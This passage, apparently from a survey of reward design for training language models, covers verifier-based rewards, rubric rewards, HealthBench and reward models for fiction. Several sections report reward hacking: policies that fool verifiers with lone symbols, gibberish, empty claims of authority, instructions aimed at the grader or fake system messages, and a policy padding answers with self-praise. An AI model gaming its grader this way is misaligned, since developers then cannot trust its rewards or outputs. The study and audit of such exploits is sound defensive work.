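Ma, Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to questions from the web. They started from about 5 million instructions collected from websites and went back to the original pages to find questions with human-written answers. They then used a Gemini model to select about a million with short answers that a verifier could check. Another Gemini model answered each question eight times, and the team dropped those it always got wrong, which were often broken, and those it always got right. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects ranging from mathematics and physics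 to finance and the humanities.

The attempts also supplied training data for the verifier. Ma, Liu and colleagues had Gemini compare each attempt with the reference, write out its reasoning and give a verdict. They then fine-tuned a model of only 1.5 billion parameters to do the same, so unlike Su and colleagues' verifier, it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

The reward is −0.5 if the program can't find a final answer in the rollout. An answer that the verifier accepts earns 1, minus 0.05 for each unit of difference in length from the reference, with the deduction capped at 0.5. For example, a correct answer four units longer than the reference earns 0.8. The penalty limits padding, but a correct answer in a full sentence can earn half as much as a terse one, so the penalty suits only short references.

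A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, and from 26.3% to 42.9% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest subset of a graduate-level science benchmark. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version of that model scored 61.8% and 41.7%. These gains are the combined effect of the questions and the verifier.

Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward by training a 7-billion-parameter policy on General-Reasoner's questions with different rewards. Rule-based checkers reject about half of the correct answers to these questions. Training with rules raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.4% to 41.4%, and adding General-Reasoner's verifier for the answers that the rules rejected raised it to 45.0%. The 3.6-point difference is about seven of the benchmark's 198 questions, so it is only suggestive evidence that the verifier helps. *Reinforcing General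 Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) proposes training without a verifier by rewarding the policy for the probability it gives to the reference answer.

### Verifiers that accept empty answers

In the same experiment, Huang and colleagues used their own verifier, and the policy's score fell to 35.9%, slightly below its score before training. The policy had learned to produce responses that the verifier accepted even though they didn't answer the question.

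The researchers built this verifier by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on about 20,000 of its own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. On mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, the verifier recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% for the original model, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. It worked as a reward for about 450 steps. Then the training reward jumped, while GPT-4o's grades for the same policy fell steeply. The policy was submitting either a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text. The original DeepSeek model, though less accurate, showed no such collapse when it supplied the reward.

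Accuracy on a fixed test set couldn't have revealed the problem, because the test set contains genuine attempts at the question. The fine-tuning data did too, so the verifier probably learned to separate right attempts from wrong ones without learning to reject responses that weren't attempts.

Huang and colleagues then tested various verifiers with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. The table shows the percentage of answers each verifier accepted for four of these kinds. A claim of authority asserts that an expert or a careful analysis has found the answer correct. An empty explanation introduces a justification but doesn't give one.

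| Verifier | Claim of authority | Empty explanation | Symbols only | Gibberish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, original | 21.7 | 25.5 | 23.6 | 20.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned to verify | 35.0 | 27.6 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier, 1.5B | 22.1 | 28.5 | 5.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 4.5 | 37.8 | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| xVerify 3B | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

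Other attempts to fool the grader included instructions addressed to it, fake system messages, and a verdict wrapped in formatting code. Larger models are generally harder to fool, but the mathematics version of the 72-billion-parameter model was far easier to fool than the general version.

The most robust verifier, xVerify, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to mislead, because the answer being graded can influence that reasoning. They also trained a policy with xVerify as the reward, and the policy's training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades. These results are a reason not to have the verifier reason in writing when it only has to decide whether two short answers match. They don't carry over to judging without a reference, where the verifier has more to work out.

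The original DeepSeek model and General-Reasoner's verifier both accepted many worthless answers, but the policies trained against them didn't exploit this, and the table doesn't show why. Developers can't tell from acceptance rates alone which flaw will cause trouble.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the policy already produces. A flaw matters early in training if the policy stumbles on it and the judge rewards it, so they multiply the two rates:

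exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

The result is the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. Suppose a run samples 256 responses per step. The policy makes an empty claim of authority in 2% of them, and the judge accepts 60% of those claims. The policy offers an empty explanation in 0.5% of the responses, and the judge accepts 90% of those explanations.

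- Claim of authority: 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1
- Empty explanation: 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2

Exposure suggests that the policy will exploit the claim of authority first, because that claim collects rewards more than twice as fast as the empty explanation. This happened in two of Lyu and colleagues' runs with almost exactly these rates. An audit of the judge alone would have pointed to the empty explanation instead.

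Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced such patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. To test the idea, the researchers therefore fine-tuned it on its own correct answers, with some replaced by worthless ones of 14 kinds, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so the frequency of each pattern changed between versions while a judge's acceptance rates stayed the same. This let them test whether frequency causes exploitation or merely accompanies it.

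In 36 training runs against seven judges, the policy began exploiting its judge in 12. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. Acceptance rate was therefore poor at predicting which pattern a policy would exploit first, though it was nearly as good as exposure at distinguishing patterns that policies exploited from those they didn't. Given one of each, exposure ranked the exploited pattern higher 97% of the time and acceptance rate did so 94% of the time.

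The results also partly explain Huang and colleagues' puzzle. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both DeepSeek verifiers. The fine-tuned verifier accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, and the original did so on 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one, which was the only run where the original's highest exposure passed 1.92. No pattern with exposure below 1.92 took hold in any of the 36 runs.

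All 12 cases occurred on hard problems, which the policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts, and none on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. GRPO explains much of this, because an accepted rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are accepted. Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit earned about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. On easy problems, an exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time may do worse than an honest attempt, in which case training discourages it. The hard and easy problems came from somewhat different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole difference.

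In ten further runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training. Six runs used policies with only two kinds of worthless answer, at 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data, and exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one known pattern, as a developer's patch would. Exposure gave the correct prediction in three of these runs, and acceptance rate in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that had taken over in the original run, another took over only 10 to 20 steps later than the first had.

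Exposure predicts only the beginning of a run, because it is calculated from the starting policy. In six runs a second pattern became common later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. Once most rollouts in a group use the same exploit, an exploit that the judge accepts more often has the advantage.

The experiments' main limitations are the small policy and the artificial seeding. Unseeded policies used no exploits within 300 steps, so the experiments don't show how often such failures arise naturally. All the problems had whole-number answers, which a program could have checked. The researchers could detect only the 14 kinds of exploit they knew, and a larger policy might find others, including fluent wrong answers that resemble the reference. In law or medicine, such answers seem more likely than a lone symbol.

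Newer judges can still be unsafe. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, rejected nearly every pattern but accepted one symbol on 84.7% of problems. A related model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted no pattern on more than 1.5%. Developers can't infer such a flaw from a model's size or release date, so they have to test for it.

### An audit before training

The measurements behind the exposure score are cheap compared with a training run. A practical audit has six steps:

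1. **Grade ordinary answers.** Have people compare a few hundred of the policy's own answers with the references, and count false positives and false negatives separately for each subject. If a rule-based checker already does well on both, use it. Otherwise let the rules accept what they can and send only the rejected answers to the verifier.
2. **Submit worthless answers.** Test every known kind on several hundred problems. Use the exact text that the policy produces where possible, because Lyu and colleagues found that one string's acceptance rate could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points. Keep the prompt, the answer extraction and the sampling settings identical to those in training.
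3. **Submit plausible wrong answers.** Change a number, a unit or a negation in the reference and see whether the verifier notices. The exposure experiments didn't cover this kind of error.
4. **Sample the starting policy.** Lyu and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 250 problems, about 5% of what one run generates. Use the prompts planned for training, hard ones included. Read some of the answers that the verifier accepted and people rejected, since these may reveal a pattern missing from the list.
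5. **Rank the patterns by exposure.** Also compare each pattern's acceptance rate with the rate for all of the policy's answers. A pattern above that average can grow, and one below it should shrink.
6. **Fix the verifier and repeat.** Reject answers with no content by rule before they reach the verifier, or choose a verifier that rejects them itself. Then run the audit again, because the next pattern on the list may be nearly as dangerous as the first.

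The value of 1.92 comes from 300-step runs with one small policy, so it is not a safety threshold for other projects. In a longer run, weaker patterns have more time to be rewarded. A pattern that never appears in 4,000 samples probably has an exposure below 0.2 at 256 responses per step, but sampling ten times as many responses per step makes the exposure ten times as high.

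## Turning quality into a rubric that a verifier can score

Many questions have no single correct answer to compare a rollout with. Two doctors may give the same patient different advice, and both may be right. They would probably still agree on some points that any good answer must include and some mistakes it must avoid. A rubric lists these points and mistakes so that a verifier can check for them.

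### Writing the criteria

The best-known recipe for training on rubrics comes from *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025; presented at ICLR 2026), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They had language models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. The model read the question and a reference answer, then listed 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake). Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a judge without specialist knowledge could check it.

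One of the medical questions concerns a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic, and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives a total of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a measure of dissolved salts). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has seven criteria, shortened here and shown with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues assigned to each label:

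| Criterion | Label | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | Important | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Interprets the base deficit as severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 |
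| Doesn't give the full dose without mentioning the risk | Pitfall | 0.9 |

The wording of a pitfall has to match the sign of its weight. Gunjal and colleagues state that they phrased pitfalls positively, so that a response earns the weight by avoiding the mistake. But their published example describes the mistake itself ("Does not mention the risks...") and has a negative weight. If a developer gave that wording a weight of +0.9, the policy would be rewarded for making the mistake.

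Generated criteria can also repeat errors in the question. In one published science example, the question is how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, which is probably a garbled "emulsifiers". The generated rubric includes an important criterion that the answer explain how immulcifiers work. A rollout that pointed out that immulcifiers don't exist would lose those points.

### From verdicts to one number

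GRPO needs one reward per rollout, so the developer has to combine the criteria. In the first of the two methods that Gunjal and colleagues tested, which they call explicit aggregation, an LLM judge gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the rollout meets:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the rollout meets it and 0 if not. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, the weights add up to 1.0 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 2.9. A rollout that misses only the important criterion scores 2.2/2.9 = 0.76, and one that misses only the essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9 = 0.66. Dividing by the total keeps rewards between 0 and 1 however many criteria a prompt has.

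An automatic checker is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1. If the task is to add the primes below 20, the criterion is that the final answer equals 77.

In implicit aggregation, the second method, the judge reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives one overall score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. The weighting is left to the judge, so nobody has to tune it. This method also takes fewer judgments. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, with rubrics averaging 7.5 criteria, so judging each criterion separately would take about 120 judgments per prompt instead of 16. But a single overall score doesn't show which criteria the rollout failed.

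Weighted sums also discard information about which criteria a response met. With the bicarbonate rubric, a rollout that omits the formula and one that omits the safe dose both score 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 if they meet every other criterion. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri et al., 2026) replaces the fixed weights with a statistical model from educational testing that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates strong answers from weak ones. Across four datasets, this method scored 1.7 points higher on average than ordinary GRPO. The statistical model can also identify which criteria are worth checking, and with half as many judgments the method came within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric.

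Another option is to replace each yes or no with the judge's probability of yes, which should produce fewer ties. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that confident judges give probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the result is often much the same as with plain verdicts.

### HealthBench

Much of the evidence on rubric rewards comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a language model grades it against criteria specific to that conversation. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of rubric research, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the benchmark, almost ten per conversation.

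Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative values for harmful or mistaken content. A reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total points for all the positive criteria. If a conversation has criteria worth +8, +4 and −6, a reply that meets only the first and last gets (8 − 6)/(8 + 4) ≈ 0.17.

A score can therefore be negative, and published descriptions differ on how negative scores are handled. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises each negative score to zero before averaging, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) averages first. If two replies score −0.4 and 0.6, the first method gives 0.3 and the second 0.1. Researchers need to know which method a paper used before comparing its scores with their own.

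### What training on rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared scoring with their rubrics to a baseline in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall, with relative gains over the baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but easier to trust, because that benchmark is multiple choice and graded without a rubric.

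A second experiment shows where the improvement on HealthBench came from. The researchers trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| Judge's instructions during training | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rate the answer using a generated rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the top row, the judge received the reference answer, and in the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric received it. The rubric and the reference each added about eight points alone, and together they added 12. Rubrics written by physicians gave 34.8%. Training the model to imitate expert answers, without reinforcement learning, gave 20.4%.

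This evidence is weakened by HealthBench's use of rubrics to grade answers, which favors a policy that has learned to satisfy rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini also provided both the training rewards and the test grades. The scores are noisy too. What appears to be the same setup as the 35.9% result scored 37.2% in a separate set of runs. That difference is larger than the one between generated and human rubrics, so the two kinds of rubric are best treated as equal.

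The same runs suggest that the exact weights matter little. Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

Rubrics also made a small judge more useful. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. But with a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% and 24.9%, so the benefit doesn't shrink steadily as judges get larger.

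### Experts or language models as authors

*RubricBench* (2026) suggests that model-written rubrics work less well than human ones, which would be a reason to keep paying physicians to write them. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers, chosen to be hard to judge, with rubrics written by people. Chen and colleagues report that replacing model-written rubrics with the human ones improved the accuracy of leading judges by an average of 27%. The models' criteria focused on features such as format and length and often missed requirements that the prompt only implied. Giving the models more computation to write rubrics did not close the gap.

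A bad rubric can make a verifier less accurate than having no rubric. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which GPT-4o chose the better of two answers 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with carelessly generated rubrics.

These results are compatible with those of Gunjal and colleagues, whose generator saw a reference answer. Without the reference, policies trained on rubrics from six models scored between 31.1% and 34.2%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote rubrics almost as useful as those of a model ten times larger. Access to references raised o3-mini's result from 32.4% to 35.9%, so in this experiment a good reference answer helped more than a larger generator.

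When there are no reference answers, developers can build rubrics from people's preferences. *OpenRubrics* (2025) shows a model a preferred answer and a rejected one, asks it for criteria that explain the difference, and keeps only rubrics that lead a judge to the same preference. A rubric can pass this filter for the wrong reason, for example if the preferred answer happens to be longer and a criterion asks for more detail. Experts can also correct rubrics drafted by a model, which takes them much less time than writing each one from scratch.

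### Fixed, prompt-specific and evolving rubrics

A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every prompt. Gunjal and colleagues tried one with four general criteria, such as correctness and conciseness. It did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics because its criteria didn't cover what each question required. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that for any fixed, finite set of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that the rubric's scores don't predict at all. This is a weak argument against using a fixed rubric for one kind of task, because the proof doesn't show that the scores would fail to predict the standards people actually have for that task.

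Fixed rubrics can work well for narrow tasks. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as keeping the question's names and numbers, and a judge scored each criterion 0, 1 or 2. They combined these scores with an automatic measure of how well the query retrieved the right documents.

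The combined reward differed between rollouts in 44% of groups. A binary reward differed in only 6.5%, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from in the other groups. The automatic measure was also graded rather than binary, so the rubric may account for only part of the difference. The trained model's retrieval results improved by up to about 6%.

Even a good prompt-specific rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every rollout in a group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects their advantages. Evolving rubrics replace such criteria during training. Chen and colleagues describe three systems:

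- OnlineRubrics compares answers from the current policy with those from an earlier or separate reference policy and writes new criteria from the differences.
- DR Tulu, a system for training research agents, adds criteria for newly found knowledge and penalties for newly detected reward hacking. It drops criteria on which rollouts barely differ.
- EvoRubrics trains the rubric writer along with the policy, so that it produces harder criteria as the policy improves.

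When a rubric evolves, a reward of 0.7 late in training isn't comparable to 0.7 at the start, so the developer needs a separate, unchanging test to tell whether the policy is improving. New criteria may also separate answers by differences that don't matter to anyone.

### Whether a checklist can capture quality

The main objection to rubrics is that an answer can contain the right items without being good. For example, suppose one rollout scored with the bicarbonate rubric recommends giving all 780 mEq at once, with no warning. A generous judge could credit it with the formula, the calculation, the patient's data and the base deficit, for a reward of 2.7/5.3 = 0.51. Another rollout recommends 150 mEq and explains in a sentence why the first dose should be small. It meets the other three criteria and scores 2.6/5.3 = 0.49, which is lower than the dangerous answer's reward.

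*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal writing, describes a Polish study of exam answers in which a judge had the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. The judge gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

Lawyers also had trouble with rubrics. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess answers to 30 commercial law tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had written each answer under instructions to aim for one of three quality levels. The lawyers scored some answers against expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs. Rankings based on the pairwise comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.150 for rankings based on the rubrics.

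The difference between individual judgments was much smaller. Lawyers favored the better answer in 66.9% of pairwise comparisons and in 54.2% of cases when they used rubrics, compared with 50% for guessing. Combining many judgments turned a modest advantage into a nearly perfect ranking. The better answers were also usually longer, and Yang and colleagues estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the pairwise method's advantage over chance. Still, about three-quarters of comparisons on single criteria were ties, which suggests that the rubrics often checked for things found in answers at every quality level.

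In training, the way a developer combines the criteria can make this problem better or worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics and measured two things. Coverage is its ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness is its score on separate criteria from physicians that were never part of the reward, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in other text. The criteria had the same wording in all three training runs:

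| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate verdicts | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the weighted sum produced a model that covered more points but gave much less appropriate advice. To see why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Training also made the answers about four times as long, but limiting their length left appropriateness at 27.1. A language model graded both coverage and appropriateness, so physicians might have judged the answers differently. The harm isn't universal, since the same method raised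 appropriateness in creative writing.

Defenders of rubrics can reply that the problem is mostly in summing the scores for each criterion. If criteria are instead grouped, and a rollout must meet every criterion in a group to get the group's reward, learning to meet one criterion adds little unless the policy often meets the others. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria. If the policy meets each of the first two 10% of the time, learning to meet the third adds only 3% of the reward it would add in a plain sum (3 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the policy meets each of them 90% of the time, learning to meet the third adds 2.4 times as much as in a plain sum. The policy therefore gains more from completing a nearly finished part of the answer than from collecting easy points elsewhere.

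*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) goes further and sets the reward to zero if a rollout fails any essential criterion. The dangerous bicarbonate answer would then get zero reward. The short, safe one would too, because it omits the formula, which the rubric also labels as essential. Strict rules like this make labeling mistakes much more harmful.

Better aggregation only partly answers the objection. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness and the overall score recovered 38%, but both policies remained well below the untrained model. Grouping still sums scores across groups, so the policy can still gain by adding material.

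Another defense is that a verdict on a single criterion gives the policy clearer feedback. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that when a judge prefers one story overall, the verdict doesn't show whether the reason was originality, coherence or style. Comparing the stories on originality alone removes that ambiguity. This argument is strongest when training targets one criterion at a time. If the developer adds all the verdicts into one reward, GRPO again receives only a single number.

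Rubrics also give a separate verdict on each requirement, so developers can see which ones an answer failed. Yang and colleagues suggest using rubrics to inform pairwise comparisons, not to replace them. *SoK* offers some support for this, reporting that a pairwise judge with a rubric matched ordinary rubric grading on US law exams. Whichever method a developer chooses, it is worth keeping some expert criteria out of the reward, because the HealthBench score rose during training even as appropriateness fell.

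## Rewarding creative writing

Doctors can list what a safe answer about sodium bicarbonate must include, but a similar list doesn't help much in judging a story about a man who returns a borrowed ladder, because a dull version can include everything the prompt asks for. Readers still prefer some versions to others, and a verifier can learn from these preferences if they are consistent enough to predict.

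### Whether a verifier can recognize good fiction

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories to a shared prompt and upvote the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written to the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as better. Votes also depend on timing and luck, so they filtered the pairs. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes, and the two counts had to differ by at least 25%. The winner had to be the later post, because older stories have had longer to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

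| Verifier | Agreement with the votes |
| --- | --- |
| Discriminative reward model, trained on the pairs | 78% |
| Generative verifier, trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judge | 73% |
| Generative verifier, trained to reason before answering | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 as LLM judge | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as LLM judge | 58% |

The trained models have 7 to 12 billion parameters and beat much larger judges, although all the judges date from 2025 or earlier. Filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small model trained on at least nine times as many loosely filtered pairs reached only 65% or 70%, depending on the filter. The version that reached 70% mostly picked the longer story.

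The generative verifier scored about six points lower with written reasoning. Fein and colleagues think the reasoning adds noise to judgments of narrative quality. Their verifier learned to reason by imitating GPT-4.1, which agreed with the votes on only 70% of pairs, so the verifier may have copied bad reasons along with good ones. A verifier might still learn useful reasoning if training rewarded it for correct verdicts.

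The 78% is also weak evidence of how well the verifier would judge the stories a policy writes during training, because the verifier learned what Reddit users like in each other's stories. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and their discriminative model picked the best and the worst of each 64. Readers preferred the model's favorite only 56.4% of the time, even though these were the stories it scored furthest apart. On five other benchmarks, which consist largely of model-written text, its accuracy ranged from 47% to 67%, with four of the five results below 54%. The researchers also read 50 of the pairs and noticed that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline, so a policy trained on this reward might well learn to end every story with one.

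WritingPreferenceBench, a 2025 benchmark, reportedly gave a very different ranking, with generative reward models far ahead of discriminative ones. Training data may explain the conflict. Fein and colleagues trained both types on pairs from the forum that supplied the test, so neither had an advantage in data. A benchmark that tests ready-made reward models also compares the data their developers used. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that data can matter. On pairs of Chinese creative texts, two leading ready-made discriminative models picked the preferred text about 56% of the time, while one the researchers had trained on their own company's preference data did so 64.7% of the time. Neither type of verifier seems to be better at judging fiction in general.

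### Learning from screenwriters

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) replaced forum votes with the choices of professional screenwriters, who judged more than 4,000 pairs of passages. The two passages in each pair continued a story from the same character profiles, earlier plot and outline. The screenwriters gave no reasons for their choices, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyze every pair in both orders. They kept an analysis only if both of its verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice.

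About 1,400 pairs remained, roughly a third. Tossing a coin for each verdict would have kept a quarter. This is a poor result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the strongest models of 2025 but had not been trained for the task.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on the surviving analyses. They then used the remaining pairs for reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for agreeing with the screenwriter and −1 for disagreeing. To get more data, they added pairs on which several leading models all gave the same verdict in both presentation orders. These pairs cost far less than pairs judged by a screenwriter, but they teach the verifier the models' shared taste, which may differ from the screenwriters'.

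They also adjusted each reward for the verifier's confidence, which they measured by entropy (how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). The multipliers turn the two basic rewards into four:

| Verdict | Confident | Unsure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Suppose the verifier judges one pair eight times and is right every time, but is confident only four times. Ordinary rewards would all be equal, so they would give no signal. The adjusted rewards average 1, so the unsure verdicts get an advantage of +0.5 and the confident ones get −0.5. The adjustment is meant to stop the verifier from overfitting to pairs it has already mastered, but in this case it makes confident, correct verdicts less likely.

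Li and colleagues report 68% agreement with human judges on a test set of 500 pairs labelled by screenwriters. They also report that a 72-billion-parameter story model trained with this verifier clearly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro in overall story quality. The 68% isn't comparable with the 78% for Reddit stories because the texts and judges were different.

### Why comparisons suit fiction better than scores

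Comparing two stories is easier for a verifier than scoring each out of ten, because scoring requires it to apply the same scale to thousands of stories, and nobody can say exactly what separates a 6 from a 7. *Rubric Curriculum RL*, by researchers at Oxford and Microsoft, bases its reward for fiction on comparisons. Its basic measure is a rollout's win rate, the share of the other rollouts in its group that it beats.

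Absolute scores also tend to saturate. If the judge scores melancholy endings highly, the policy soon learns to give every story one, and all the stories score close to the maximum, with little difference between good and bad ones. In a pairwise comparison, the judge still has to choose between two melancholy stories. Each comparison produces one win and one loss, so win rates average 0.5 and can't all rise towards the maximum.

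Win rates have three drawbacks:

- They ignore the size of a difference. A story that is barely better than the other seven can win every comparison, just as one that is far better would.
- The average reward stays flat however much the policy improves, so it can't show progress.
- The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size.

### Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues at Alibaba trained a generative verifier that always compares exactly two texts, which they found made training simpler and the comparisons more accurate. Like DeepSeek-GRM, from which they adapted it, the verifier writes its own principles, critiques the texts and scores them. It starts from some general principles of good writing and gives scores from 0 to 10.

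During its own training, the verifier received a reward of +1 when it scored the preferred text at least two points higher than the other, 0 for a tie and −1 when it scored the preferred text lower. If the preferred text scored higher by less than two points, the reward was half the margin, so scores of 7.5 and 7.0 gave 0.25. This encouraged the verifier to separate similar texts more clearly.

To train the policy, Jia and colleagues introduced an algorithm called bootstrapped relative policy optimization, or BRPO. It works in four steps:

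1. The policy writes a group of rollouts, for example 16.
2. The software picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The verifier compares the group with the reference. A rollout that beats it gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1.
4. If the results are too one-sided, the software drops the group. With 14 wins and two losses, the sum is 12, and 12/16 = 0.75 is above the limit of 0.6.

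BRPO's reference is a rollout from the current policy, not an answer known to be good. It improves as the policy does, whereas a fixed reference would soon be too easy to beat. BRPO also needs only about 16 comparisons per group, while comparing every pair would take 120. The reward is noisier, however, because a middling story gets +1 or −1 depending on which rollout the software happened to pick as the reference.

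The researchers trained Qwen3-32B directly from its pretrained version and compared the result with GRPO on a discriminative reward model:

| Training | WritingBench | Company's own test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Discriminative reward model with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise verifier with BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The policy that scored highest on WritingBench, a public benchmark, had begun to write gibberish. It had also learned to append explanations of how well it had met the request. These explanations made up about 22% of its average answer, compared with about 4% for the policy trained with the pairwise verifier.

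On the same Chinese creative texts, the pairwise verifier picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the discriminative model. The less accurate verifier seems to have trained the better writer, but the two runs also used different algorithms, so either the verifier or the algorithm could be responsible. The company's test also relied on a grader that Jia and colleagues had trained on preferences for answers to the test's 211 prompts.

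Human judges also compared a second pair of policies, both trained from an already fine-tuned model. Out of 166 answers, they preferred the policy trained with the pairwise verifier 28 times and the one trained with the discriminative model 18 times, with 120 ties. This small difference could easily be due to chance. The advantage over the fine-tuned model itself, 47 to 13 with 106 ties, is much more convincing.

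### The generation-verification gap

It may seem odd that a verifier only slightly better than a coin toss can train a good writer. The explanation in *Rubric Curriculum RL* is that a model can improve as long as it is better at picking good stories than at writing them. The researchers define the generation-verification gap as

gap = average quality of the story the model picks from N − average quality of a single story

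The model has a gap if this is positive for some N. In the test, Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrote N stories to a prompt, compared every pair and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2 then judged the picks. They won more than half the time even when N was 2, and more often as N increased. The gap was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model at every N. GPT-5.2's judgments stand in for true quality, so the test strictly shows only that a small model can predict which of its own stories a larger model will judge better.

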